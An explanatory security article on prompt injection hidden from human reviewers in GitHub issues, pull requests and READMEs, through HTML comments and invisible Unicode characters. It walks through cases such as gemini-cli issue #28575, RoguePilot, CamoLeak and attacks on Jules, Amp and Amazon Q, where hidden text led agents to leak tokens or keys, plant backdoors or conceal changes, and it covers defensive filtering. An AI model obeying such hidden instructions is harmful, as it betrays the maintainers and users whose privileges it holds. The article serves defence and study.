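# Instructions hidden from human reviewers in GitHub issues and comments

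## How the same issue gives a person and an agent different text

GitHub is a website where people keep a software project's code in a *repository* and discuss changes to it. Anyone with an account can report a bug or request a feature in a public project by opening an *issue*, a numbered page with a title, a description and a thread of comments. People propose changes to the code by opening a *pull request*, a similar page that also contains the proposed change. The project's *maintainers*, who have permission to change its code, read these pages and decide what to act on.

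People write GitHub issues, pull requests and comments in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and other formatting. GitHub converts this source, the *raw text*, into a formatted page, the *rendered view*. An author can put passages in the raw text that a person looking at the rendered view cannot see. Such *hidden text* has ordinary uses, such as notes to whoever edits the page next, but it becomes a security problem when software reads the raw text and acts on it, as AI agents now do in many repositories.

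### What repository agents do and what starts them

A *repository agent* is an AI system that reads a repository's discussions and acts on them. It combines a large language model with software that gives the model tools, such as one for adding labels or one for running commands. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study from the security company Radware, distinguishes four classes of agent that differ in what they read and what they can do.

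*Triage agents* label newly filed issues, look for duplicates and set priorities. They usually run in GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's own scripts, called *workflows*, when something happens in the repository. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) presents triage as the "hello world" of this kind of automation, a beginner's first exercise. The agent it describes analyses each new issue, looks through the code and the other issues, posts a comment and applies labels from a fixed set. Elastic's *Duplicate Issue Detector* is a narrower agent that other projects can install. When somebody opens an issue, it posts a notice if it finds an earlier one on the same matter.

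*Code review agents* comment on pull requests, and some can approve a change or ask for revisions. *CI agents* work inside continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change. They can run shell commands on the machine that does the testing, which often holds passwords and access tokens. *Coding agents* write the changes themselves. Some run in the cloud after a person assigns them an issue, and others are assistants in a developer's editor, which may fetch issues and comments on demand through a connector such as the Model Context Protocol.

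Some of these agents run only when a person calls on them. Many start on an event, often one that any account can cause, such as the opening of an issue. Either way, the agent reads text written by people outside the project, and it tends to hold privileges they lack, such as a token that can write to the repository or access to the workflow's secrets. An outsider who cannot change the project's code can therefore supply text to an agent that can.

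### Indirect prompt injection

Those words matter because a language model receives its instructions and the text it works on as a single stream of tokens, the small units of text it processes. The developer of a triage agent writes instructions ("label this issue with one of the following"), the surrounding software adds the text of the issue, and the model has no reliable way to tell the two apart. If the issue contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions, called the *payload*, in content that a model will read while doing a task for someone else. Developers can mark off the untrusted text with delimiters and instruct the model to treat it as data, but an attacker can type the delimiters too. Nakibly and Babo used delimiters this way when they used language models to classify the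 hidden text they had collected, and they had to delete forged copies from that text. A successful injection can make a chatbot give a wrong or biased answer, and it can make an agent with tools run a command, change a label or leak a secret.

### From the text box to two readers

When someone submits a bug report on GitHub's issue page, GitHub stores the Markdown. The text then takes one route to a person's browser and another to a program.

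Text goes through several steps before it reaches the browser. GitHub lists the steps for repository files in the documentation of *github-markup*, the software library that performs the first one. A converter turns the markup into HTML, the language in which browsers receive pages. A sanitiser then removes whatever could harm the reader, such as scripts and inline styles (formatting commands attached to a single passage). Later steps colour the code samples and add emoji, task lists and automatic links. Issues use the same dialect of Markdown as files, and Nakibly and Babo also describe github.com as stripping inline styles.

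Text can drop out of the person's view at more than one point on this route. The simplest case is the *HTML comment*, a passage between two markers that browsers and GitHub never display. GitHub's guide for people who write on the site, *Basic writing and formatting syntax*, documents this as a way to hide content from the rendered Markdown. The passage stays in the stored text but is absent from the formatted page. Certain Unicode characters can reach the page but have no visible shape, so the reader loses them only when the browser draws the text. If an author sets a sentence in letters of zero size, the sanitiser on github.com removes the style and the sentence shows. A package registry or an editor's preview that renders the same file itself may keep the style and hide the sentence.

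Programs instead read issues through GitHub's API (application programming interface), which returns data rather than web pages. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*, a program can request the body of an issue as raw Markdown, plain text, rendered HTML, or all three, and it gets raw Markdown if it does not specify a form. The API counts every pull request as an issue, so the same default applies to pull request descriptions, and GitHub documents it for comments as well. Raw Markdown does not go through the conversion and sanitising that GitHub applies to text shown in a browser. A developer therefore has to act deliberately to keep hidden text away from an agent, and according to Nakibly and Babo, most agents receive the raw Markdown.

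A person can also read the source, but has to think of doing so. GitHub's writing guide describes a "Code" button that switches a Markdown file from the rendered view to its source, but describes no such button for issues. Someone reading a tidy bug report has little reason to look for one.

### Issue #28575 of gemini-cli

Nakibly and Babo took their main example from a census of GitHub's public discussions. In July 2026, somebody opened issue #28575 in google-gemini/gemini-cli, the repository for Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. According to the title, the tool crashed on startup when the API key, which identifies the user to Google's service, contained special characters. A maintainer who opened the page saw an ordinary bug report.

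The raw text also contained an HTML comment, which the attacker had written as a system notice to the project's deduplication agent, the triage agent that checks whether a new issue repeats an old one. The attacker told the agent that it was in a special maintenance mode, which the attacker had invented, and that its only task for the moment was to verify the system's integrity. The supposed verification was a single shell command that would have copied the workflow's GitHub token, the credential the job uses to act on the repository, into the workflow's environment, a set of named values that later steps of the same job can read.

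The comment named the agent's shell tool correctly. Nakibly and Babo infer from such names that an attacker has read the project's workflow definitions, because the names appear nowhere else. The command also encoded the token before storing it, which defeats GitHub's automatic blanking of secrets in logs. The stored value's name resembled the agent's normal output, so a later step might well have printed or posted it, and anyone able to read the result could then have decoded the token.

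The study does not establish whether a live agent obeyed the hidden instructions. Nakibly and Babo ran no payload against a real system. They replayed issue #28575 offline with five current models, giving each the raw text and imitation tools that recorded requested commands without executing them. None of the five carried out the attack. This is limited reassurance, because each model answered only once, under a system prompt that approximated the project's own, and the attacker's intended agent may run on a different model.

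The damage from an obedient agent would also have depended on how the project had set up its workflow. Elastic's sample configuration for its duplicate detector gives the job modest permissions. The job can read the code and write to issues and discussions, so a thief with its GitHub token could post comments but not push code. (The sample also gives the job a Copilot credential, which a thief might want more.) Google recommends a further limit for agents built on Gemini CLI. *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, which introduced the tool's GitHub integration, describes an allowlist with which a project approves each shell command the agent may run. A strict allowlist could have blocked the command in #28575 even if the model had requested it.

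### When concealment matters

How much an attacker gains by hiding a payload depends on whether a person stands between the issue and the agent.

Only users with write access to a repository can start Copilot cloud agent (earlier called Copilot coding agent), GitHub's agent for working on assigned issues, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. But an outsider can write the issue itself, and a maintainer who finds the request reasonable can assign it to the agent. The safeguard at that point is the maintainer's judgement, which is based on the rendered view. Most people would not assign an issue that visibly contained a demand for credentials. If the demand is in an HTML comment, the maintainer doesn't see it, but the agent receives it unless a filter removes it. GitHub lists such hidden messages among the agent's known risks, and removes HTML comments and other hidden characters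 before the input reaches the agent.

In gemini-cli, by contrast, the labelling workflow runs immediately after somebody creates an issue, according to Google's *Automation and triage processes*. A maintainer may not have looked at the issue by then, so an instruction written in full view would reach the model just as surely as a hidden one. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier demonstrations in which researchers extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents using only issue comments and pull request titles, which are the most visible text on the page.

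Even so, whoever opened #28575 hid the payload, and attackers commonly place one after a plausible visible report. Nakibly and Babo say this helps the item survive human inspection. A maintainer who saw a command for copying the workflow's token would presumably delete the issue, replace the token and check what the agent had done, but would leave a complaint about special characters alone. When Nakibly and Babo fetched #28575 again on November 10, 2026, more than three months after it appeared, the hidden comment was still there for other agents to read.

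Many arrangements fall between these two. A developer may ask an editor assistant to fix a numbered issue after reading it carefully or without opening it, and concealment helps the attacker only in the first case. GitHub also lets projects set up automations that start Copilot cloud agent in response to an event. By default these ignore events from users without write access, but a project can switch that protection off. An outsider's issue can then start the agent before anyone has read it, and hiding the payload again only helps the attacker avoid notice afterwards.

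### Issues and READMEs

Most of the hidden text addressed to agents that Nakibly and Babo found in issues came from the projects themselves, as notes to their own agents. In a typical attack through an issue, however, an outsider targets the project's agents. If the attack works, the agent becomes what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none. By contrast, maintainers write a project's README, the file that introduces it to visitors, and the agents that read it belong to those visitors, as when a developer asks a coding assistant to build a library into an application. A maintainer who attacks through a README has to be willing to harm the users of their own project.

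In the README of a project called omron-subnet, Nakibly and Babo found a hidden, encoded instruction for any language model reading the file to buy a certain cryptocurrency token. The project's lead developer had put it there. The README of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an AI model project, contained a hidden instruction for coding agents to run the entire download, launch and training sequence without asking the user to confirm.

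Cases like these led Nakibly and Babo to define an attack by its victim. The same words can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them and whose agent they address. A project can configure its own triage agent by telling it to skip an issue, but it is an attack when an outsider tells the same agent to skip a security check. Pull requests complicate this because each side can write text that the other side's agent reads. The contributor writes the description, which the project's review agent reads. But GitHub also copies the project's template into each new pull request, and the template may contain hidden notes for the agent that the contributor is using to fill it in.

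## Instructions hidden in HTML comments

An HTML comment starts with `<!--` and ends with `-->`. Web developers use these comments for notes in a page's source, and GitHub's Markdown accepts them too. An author can hide a sentence in an issue just by typing these markers around it. The sentence remains plain text, so a model can read it without decoding anything.

Nakibly and Babo attribute the technique's popularity to its convenience. An HTML comment is invisible on the page, requires no unusual characters or styling, and doesn't stand out because people already use these comments for many legitimate purposes. They searched issues and pull requests only for HTML comments, so their figures for those pages cannot show whether people prefer comments to other hiding techniques. In READMEs, they searched for four hiding techniques, and 105 of the 107 projects with hidden text for AI agents used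 HTML comments.

Many of the legitimate comments come from templates. Apache's *Update PR template by commenting out instructions (#278)* gives a typical reason. Some contributors were leaving the template's instructions in their pull requests, so a developer moved the instructions into HTML comments, which are visible during editing but not on the rendered page. Akarys42 (2021) made the same change to another project's issue templates to reduce clutter from leftover messages. GitHub copies a template into every new item, so an ordinary bug report may contain several hidden passages that its author did not write.

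Bots also add HTML comments. Before Nakibly and Babo could look for instructions to agents, they had to discard review bots' notes on their own progress, notices about preview versions of a site, and debugging data from bots that update a project's dependencies. A maintainer who finds an HTML comment in the raw text therefore has to read it to tell whether it contains instructions to an agent.

### Where an HTML comment begins and ends

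Text between `<!--` and `-->` is not always hidden. GitHub's Markdown specification has one set of rules for an HTML comment that starts a line and a stricter set for one inside a paragraph.

When a comment starts a line, its opening marker may be indented by up to three spaces. The comment continues to the first line that contains the closing marker, even across blank lines, which end most other kinds of HTML in Markdown. If the closing marker is missing, the comment continues to the end of the document, or to the end of the quotation or list item that contains it, which can accidentally hide the rest of a bug report. Text after the closing marker on the same line is visible, but GitHub does not apply Markdown formatting to it.

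The text of an HTML comment inside a paragraph may not contain two hyphens in a row, end with a hyphen, or begin with certain characters that resemble the closing marker. If it breaks one of these rules, the comment counts as ordinary text under the specification, and the reader sees it along with its markers. Many command-line options begin with two hyphens, so a command placed in a comment in mid-paragraph may be visible.

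Code samples are the most important exception. GitHub treats code as literal text, so an HTML comment inside it appears on the page as typed. This applies to blocks between lines of backticks or tildes, blocks indented by four spaces, and inline code. Nakibly and Babo's detector ignores these comments because a person can see them.

When code blocks and HTML comments overlap, the one that opens first determines what the reader sees. A code block that starts inside an open HTML comment is completely hidden, while an HTML comment that starts inside an open code block is fully visible. A program that simply deletes everything between a comment's opening and closing markers will therefore remove code that a person can see. It will also miss a hidden passage that has no closing marker.

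### How attackers arrange the item

Issue #28575 of gemini-cli puts its payload after an ordinary bug report, which is the usual arrangement. According to Nakibly and Babo, the visible part is often a short bug description or a typo fix. The order matters mainly for human readers, since a triage agent receives the whole body at once.

The hidden part often imitates something the project might have written for its own agents. In openai/codex, the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, issue #16733 contained a supposed update to the labelling agent's instructions. In microsoft/agent-framework, issue #7177 contained a note to the project's triage classifier, with a claim that somebody had already reviewed the issue and an order to output the values that would let it through. Three issues in one of Microsoft's Azure repositories contained a fake triage runbook, a set of operating steps, with instructions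 for the agent to change the labels on another pull request and conceal the change. Projects do leave hidden notes for their own agents, but Nakibly and Babo found no attacker who had copied a format that the targeted project actually used.

An attacker can also hide instructions that claim no false authority. Kings_Herald is a small game bot for the chat service Discord. It files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One user asked for a new command, and the hidden part of the resulting issue contained instructions for the agent to award that user a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review. The payload was a few sentences of plain English. It would work on any agent that treats a user's request as a specification, because it looks like one.

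Some attackers also encode the text inside the HTML comment. The encoded instruction in the omron-subnet README was a string of hexadecimal digits that stand for letters. In shrec/UltrafastSecp256k1, an attacker filed the same request twice and obfuscated the characters the second time. Nakibly and Babo interpret both as attempts to get past automated filters, since a person would not have seen the text anyway. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases will find none in a string of digits, but a capable model may still decode them.

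Encoding has a drawback for the attacker, though, because the model must decode the text before it can obey. In Nakibly and Babo's offline replay, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna was the only one of five models to carry out any of the attacks. It ran the commands in the first of the two UltrafastSecp256k1 issues but not those in the second. This is weak evidence that the encoding made the difference, because it comes from a single pair of issues with one answer to each. Encoding also doesn't help against a filter that deletes all HTML comments.

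Encoding can serve other purposes in the same attacks. The Kings_Herald payload included a suggestion that the agent encode the beneficiary's name in the code it wrote, which would have made the backdoor harder for a human reviewer to spot. In #28575, the encoding applied to the stolen token. Neither use of encoding hides the instructions, so a filter that reads the HTML comment could still catch both attacks.

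### RoguePilot

In February 2026 the cloud security company Orca Security disclosed an attack it named RoguePilot. The attack affected GitHub Codespaces, which gives developers a ready-made working environment in the cloud with the Copilot assistant built in. A developer can open a codespace from a repository, commit, pull request or issue.

Researchers at Orca Security started with an ordinary GitHub issue requesting a dark-mode switch for a dashboard. They first added a visible line at the end telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, and Copilot did. They noted that developers could easily flag such a line as malicious, but that putting it in an HTML comment would leave only the feature request visible.

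As soon as a developer opened a codespace from an issue, GitHub automatically gave Copilot the issue's description as a prompt, including any text hidden in HTML comments. The description arrived where the user's own instructions normally go, which probably made Copilot less likely to treat it as a stranger's words than if it had fetched the issue as reference material.

In the demonstration, the hidden instructions led Copilot to read the codespace's GitHub token and send it to an outside server. The token usually grants read and write access to the repository, so Orca Security describes the result as a full repository takeover. Besides the prompt injection, the attack relied on a gap in the rule that confined Copilot to the project's folder, and on an editor feature that automatically fetched web addresses named in certain files.

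Orca Security says GitHub responded promptly and worked with Orca throughout the remediation. The Hacker News credits the patch to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, while SecurityWeek credits it to GitHub. None of the three describes what changed. GitHub may have stopped passing hidden text to Copilot, closed one of the two other gaps, or done something else. GitHub's filter for Copilot cloud agent is not evidence of what changed in Codespaces, because the two are separate products.

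The fix for another finding on the same route is better documented. In *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, ahacker1 explains that clicking "code with agent mode" in an issue opens a codespace where Copilot automatically acts on the description. The fix made Copilot ask the user before taking sensitive actions, such as changing certain configuration files. Such a confirmation leaves the hidden text in the prompt but gives the user a chance to stop what follows.

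### CamoLeak

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on Copilot Chat, the assistant that answers developers' questions on GitHub. Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the company, found the vulnerability in June 2025. Legit Security rated it 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, and disclosed it publicly in October.

Mayraz first wrote a visible instruction to Copilot in a pull request's description, then moved it into an HTML comment there, and it worked both times. After the move, anyone who opened the pull request saw only the visible description. The repository's owner received the usual notification, but it did not include the hidden text.

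Copilot Chat uses the page that the user has open as context. When Mayraz logged in under a different account, visited the pull request and used Copilot Chat, his hidden instructions entered that user's conversation. A reviewer who asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request would therefore have unknowingly given it the payload. Copilot Chat also worked with the reviewer's permissions, so the attacker did not need their own access to the reviewer's private repositories.

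Mayraz made Copilot recommend a malicious software package to the other user. He also made it retrieve the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from an issue in a private project, search a user's code for Amazon cloud keys, and send out the results through images in its reply. He demonstrated this on Legit Security's own private repository, and the company does not report any attack on real users. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) nonetheless classifies the case as an AI incident, although its explanation refers in part to the risk of a breach and to potential harm.

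GitHub fixed the vulnerability by August 14, 2025. Legit Security says it did so by disabling images in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub told Mayraz it had banned the use of Camo, GitHub's relay for outside images, to leak sensitive user information. Both accounts describe blocking the way the data left, and neither mentions any change to what Copilot Chat reads.

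### The input route and the fixes

In both cases GitHub's own software delivered the raw description to the model, and nothing removed the text that the person could not see. The attacker only had to write in a public text box and wait for a developer to open a codespace or ask a question, without persuading anyone to paste a prompt or install a tool. Mayraz's test also showed that Copilot did not discount an instruction for being inside an HTML comment.

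Both attacks needed a person to act first, so hiding the instructions mattered more than it does in automatic triage. The token stolen in RoguePilot was usually limited to the repository in use, while CamoLeak exposed whatever the Copilot Chat user could read, including private projects unrelated to the pull request.

As GitHub and Legit Security describe it, the CamoLeak fix disabled images to block data theft through them, but left the hidden text in place. Disabling images would not have prevented Copilot from recommending a malicious package. It also would not have stopped a simpler version of the theft that Mayraz describes, in which Copilot puts the private data into a link and the user clicks on it. Unless GitHub also made changes it did not announce, someone could still have used an HTML comment in a pull request to influence Copilot Chat's answers after August 14.

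GitHub had taken the same approach before. Simon Willison (2024) describes how it fixed an earlier leak from Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor by disabling images from untrusted domains, and he lists similar image leaks in chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. This kind of fix closes the image channel whether the instructions are hidden or visible, whereas a filter for HTML comments does nothing about visible instructions. But each fix blocks only one way to leak data, and an agent with a shell and network access has many. Orca Security recommends that vendors treat the text of issues and pull requests as untrusted and avoid prompting agents with it automatically, and also that they restrict automatic downloads and shorten the life of tokens. The risk of relying on such restrictions alone became clearer in April 2026, when, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*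 reports, a researcher got a hidden HTML comment to GitHub's Copilot agent through an assigned issue and then bypassed all three protections meant to contain the agent.

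## Instructions written in invisible Unicode characters

A maintainer can find a hidden HTML comment by reading the raw text, but this doesn't work for instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, because most programs display nothing for them there either. To find them, the maintainer has to look at the characters' numeric codes.

### How tag characters spell a message

Unicode gives every character a number, its *code point*, which programmers write in hexadecimal (base 16, with the letters A to F as the digits after 9). The first 128 code points match ASCII, the older code for unaccented English letters, digits and punctuation. Capital A is hexadecimal 41 in ASCII and U+0041 in Unicode.

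The *Unicode tag characters*, in the range U+E0000 to U+E007F, mirror the ASCII characters at higher code points. Each tag letter's code point is its ASCII code plus hexadecimal E0000, so the tag version of A is U+E0041. The characters originally marked the language of a text. Unicode deprecated that use and later reused the characters in a few flag emoji. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, quotes a Unicode standard under which software that does not support tags displays them as invisible, without affecting neighbouring characters.

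A detector can decode characters in the tag range by subtracting hexadecimal E0000 from each code point. For example, U+E0068 and U+E0069 in an issue's raw text become 68 and 69, the ASCII codes for "h" and "i", so the hidden word is "hi". A detector that works on stored bytes would look for F3 A0 81 A8 and F3 A0 81 A9, which are the same two characters in UTF-8, the usual storage format for web text. Either detector should check the neighbouring characters before raising an alarm, because a short run of tags after a black flag emoji may be part of a flag.

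*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that no mainstream terminal, chat program or editor panel ships a font with a visible shape for tag characters, so a person asked to approve a tool sees its description without the hidden part. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, demonstrates the effect with a file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. A script that lists the file's code points finds twelve tag characters between the brackets, spelling the blog's name. Some readers saw gibberish instead, apparently because their browsers had guessed the wrong character encoding for the file.

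### Zero-width characters, variation selectors and overrides

Tag characters are the only invisible characters that correspond letter for letter to readable text. An author who uses the others needs a code.

*Zero-width characters*, including the zero-width space (U+200B), the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero-width joiner (U+200D), take up no space on the line. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes how two of them can stand for 0 and 1. The letter h is 01101000 in binary, so it takes eight invisible characters. The scheme can encode any data, but the hidden part gets long quickly and the reader has to know the code. Any other pair of invisible characters also works. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, Rehberger uses the invisible times and invisible plus signs, which Unicode provides for mathematical notation.

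*Variation selectors* normally follow a visible character and choose between forms of it, such as a plain black heart and a red emoji heart. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so an author can encode a message of any length as selectors and attach it to a single emoji. Rehberger credits the technique to Paul Butler and adds that the emoji appears to be unnecessary.

*Bidirectional overrides* are characters that change the order in which software displays text. They exist for documents that mix left-to-right scripts, such as English, with right-to-left scripts, such as Arabic. An override carries no message of its own, and the letters it affects stay visible. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) explains that an author can use overrides to swap the displayed order of segments in a file, so that code appears to do one thing but does another.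 In an issue, an override could make an instruction look scrambled or harmless to a person while the agent receives the letters in their stored order.

### Why a model can read what the screen leaves out

A language model receives text through a tokeniser, software that converts the stored characters directly into tokens without rendering them as the shapes a person sees on a screen. Invisible characters therefore reach the model with the rest of the text unless something removes them first.

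Researchers have repeatedly shown that some models follow instructions written in invisible characters. In January 2024 Riley Goodside pasted text containing tag characters into ChatGPT, and the hidden text made it call an image generator. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* reports that Grok, the chatbot on Twitter, was also vulnerable, and identifies indirect prompt injection as the main risk. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers hide tag characters in assignments to recognise answers from students who pasted the assignment into a chatbot.

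A model that receives the invisible characters may not interpret them as instructions. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Rehberger tests the coding assistant Windsurf with two models. Windsurf's own SWE-1 seemed to detect the characters but did not interpret them as instructions, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 did and called a web tool.

The reasons for these differences are less certain. Rehberger conjectured in 2024 that models had learned to handle tag characters because their training data contained them. The way these characters are encoded as bytes may also help. In the byte listing on Language Log, every tag letter begins with the same two bytes, and the last one or two bytes follow the ASCII code in a regular way. Many tokenisers break rare characters into bytes, and a model could learn the pattern from relatively few examples. Nobody in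 these accounts tests either explanation by examining a model's vocabulary or training data.

### How often models decode and obey

Most published tests report only whether the trick worked. The security company FireTail tried tag characters on six chatbots in 2025. They worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. In *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), FireTail hid text in variation selectors instead. That worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Claude.

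In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models follow hidden instructions. He wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each, encoded in tag characters or zero-width binary, to reply with a particular wrong answer. A response counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Some prompts gave no sign that anything was hidden, while others included a system prompt that named the relevant code points or explained the whole encoding. Graves tested five models, each with and without a tool for executing Python, and collected 8,308 responses.

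| Model | Without tool | With Python tool | Tag characters | Zero-width binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The first two columns combine both codes, and the last two combine the runs with and without the tool. With the tool, a model could write a short program to do the subtraction, and the compliant responses typically contained such a program.

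These averages overstate the danger from a stranger's text, because three of the four kinds of prompt included a hint. Without a hint or a tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and the code. With both a hint and the tool, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in tag characters every time. Graves therefore treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can decode, and those without hints as a measure of what they do spontaneously.

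The distinction is less clear on GitHub. Graves assumes that an attacker who controls only a document cannot supply the hint, but whoever writes an issue can put a hint in its visible part. In two of his attacks on coding agents, described below, Rehberger put a short visible phrase before the hidden characters and found that this made the attack more reliable. Nobody has measured how much such a phrase helps compared with a hint in the system prompt, which models usually give more weight. The visible phrase would explain the apparent conflict between FireTail's finding that Claude resisted and Rehberger's finding that it often obeyed.

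Graves also tested whether an order to ignore all previous instructions works better than a plain request. With the order, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. But the order appeared only alongside the full explanation of the code, while the plain requests seem to include the prompts without hints, so Sonnet's rise may come from the explanation rather than the wording.

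Graves used trivia questions, which differ greatly from issue triage, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The offline replay by Nakibly and Babo used newer models, but every attack in it was in an HTML comment, so it doesn't show how those models handle invisible Unicode characters.

### Jules, Amp and Amazon Q

In 2025 Rehberger reported the same weakness to the makers of three coding agents, and only one of the three attacks started from a GitHub issue.

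For Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger tested Google's coding agent, Jules, by filing an issue in his own repository with a visible request for a trivial comment in the program's main function. After the request, he wrote instructions in invisible Tag characters to add another function, then compile and run the program. When he asked Jules to look at the issue, it drew up a plan, which was approved automatically, and did all of this in one go.

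On August 15, 2025, Rehberger tried a newer feature that hands an issue to Jules when somebody gives it a "jules" label. Jules copied the issue's text, including the invisible characters, and its interface again showed only the harmless request. The expanded steps of its plan did mention the extra function, so a user who read them could have caught the attack without seeing the instruction. He notes that models do not always follow invisible text.

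He had reported the underlying behaviour of the Gemini models to Google on February 22, 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. The models were less capable then, and he says they began to follow invisible instructions frequently with Gemini 2.5. He reported the problem in Jules on May 26, 2025. When he published in August, Jules had left its test phase and, as far as he could tell, Google had not fixed the problem. In October, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), Google declined to fix the same weakness in the Gemini assistant. That decision does not show whether Google later fixed Jules, so a team that uses Jules should test it with a harmless hidden word before relying on it.

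The clearest successful attack was on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, hidden characters led the agent to find an API key on the developer's machine and send it out in a web address. Rehberger reported the vulnerability on June 14, 2025, and Sourcegraph quickly fixed it, apparently by removing the characters from the input.

Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for the VS Code editor, has more than a million downloads. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an attack in which Rehberger put the invisible characters in a file rather than an issue. The assistant followed the hidden instructions, and by combining them with a separate flaw he could run any command on the developer's computer. The attack was less reliable than one in ordinary text, because the Claude models behind the assistant sometimes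 refused. Rehberger reported it on July 5, 2025, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, declared it resolved on August 8. AWS told him that it would not publish an advisory or an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, so developers with an old version would have had no public notice from AWS telling them to update.

All three products took in outside text without first removing the invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* shows that the technique also works in the skill files that some agents load, but strangers do not normally write those files.

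### Who should remove the characters

Rehberger says he reported the behaviour to every major model vendor, and that to his knowledge only OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach its models. In *Sneaky Bits* he had credited "a few vendors" with fixes at this level, without naming them. He understood that Anthropic did not intend to change its models, which left developers who build on Claude to deal with the characters themselves. According to Android Authority, Google called the attack on Gemini social engineering and put the responsibility on the user.

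Google's position is hardest to defend for GitHub issues. Social engineering means tricking a person, and people can learn to spot tricks, but a maintainer cannot judge text they cannot see. The user's remaining protection is to inspect the agent's plan, which worked with Jules only because the plan happened to reveal the extra function.

A single filter at the API, the interface through which developers send text to a model, can cover every product built on that model. Rehberger argues that everything built on Gemini inherited the problem because Google did not filter there. GPT-5.2's results in *Reverse CAPTCHA* suggest how effective such a filter can be, since the model almost never followed instructions in tag characters, even with the tool and the full explanation. Graves suspects that the design of OpenAI's tokeniser explains this. If Rehberger is right, a simpler explanation is that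 the characters never reached the model. But GPT-5.2 followed instructions in zero-width binary about 70% of the time when it had the tool and a hint, so any protection covered only tag characters.

An application's developer knows more about the text than the model vendor does. A vendor that deleted every invisible character from every request would damage Persian documents for all its customers, while the developer of a triage agent can filter strangers' issues and leave the project's own files alone. Amp shows that this can be done quickly. But every developer has to know about the problem. AWS, which both sells access to models and had to repair Amazon Q, addresses its advice to application developers. Both vendors and developers can filter, and Graves, who would prefer a filter in the tokeniser itself, also recommends cleaning the input and watching for tool calls that decode Unicode.

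### Filtering without damaging ordinary text

The basic filter for tag characters deletes every code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F before the text reaches the model. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* provides code for this and explains how a common version fails.

A filter that deletes tag characters in one pass can fail in languages such as Java, which store characters with high code points as two halves, called surrogates. An attacker can place one complete pair between the two halves of another. When the filter deletes the inner pair, the outer halves join to form a new tag character. AWS's solution repeats the deletion until nothing changes and also deletes stray halves. Python does not join the halves in this way, so one pass is enough.

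AWS's Java sample deletes some rare Chinese characters by mistake. It shortens each code point to its last sixteen bits before checking whether it is an unpaired surrogate, and the last sixteen bits of these characters fall in the surrogate range. Few issues will contain such characters, but projects that copy the sample should correct the check.

Removing tag characters also breaks the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. Each consists of a black flag followed by tag characters for the region and a closing tag, so after filtering the model receives a plain black flag. AWS considers this a minor loss, which is reasonable for most projects. A more careful filter can keep those three exact sequences and delete every other tag character. It should check the whole sequence, since an attacker could also put a black flag before a hidden message.

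The other invisible characters have many more ordinary uses:

- Variation selectors choose between the text and emoji versions of a symbol, and between forms of some letters. Without them, a red heart may turn into a black one.
- The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, such as a family, and affects how letters join in some Indian scripts.
- The zero-width non-joiner is part of Persian spelling, where it keeps letters within a word from connecting. Deleting it produces a misspelling.

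Nakibly and Babo decoded the invisible characters in two million READMEs by hand and found that almost all were of these kinds or were left over from copying and pasting. Nearly all alerts from a detector that flags every invisible character would therefore be false.

The damage is limited when the filter changes only the agent's copy. People still see the original issue, and a triage agent can label a bug report that contains a misspelt Persian word. The damage is worse when a coding agent copies the filtered text into the project, for example to correct a translation, because the error then reaches the program's users.

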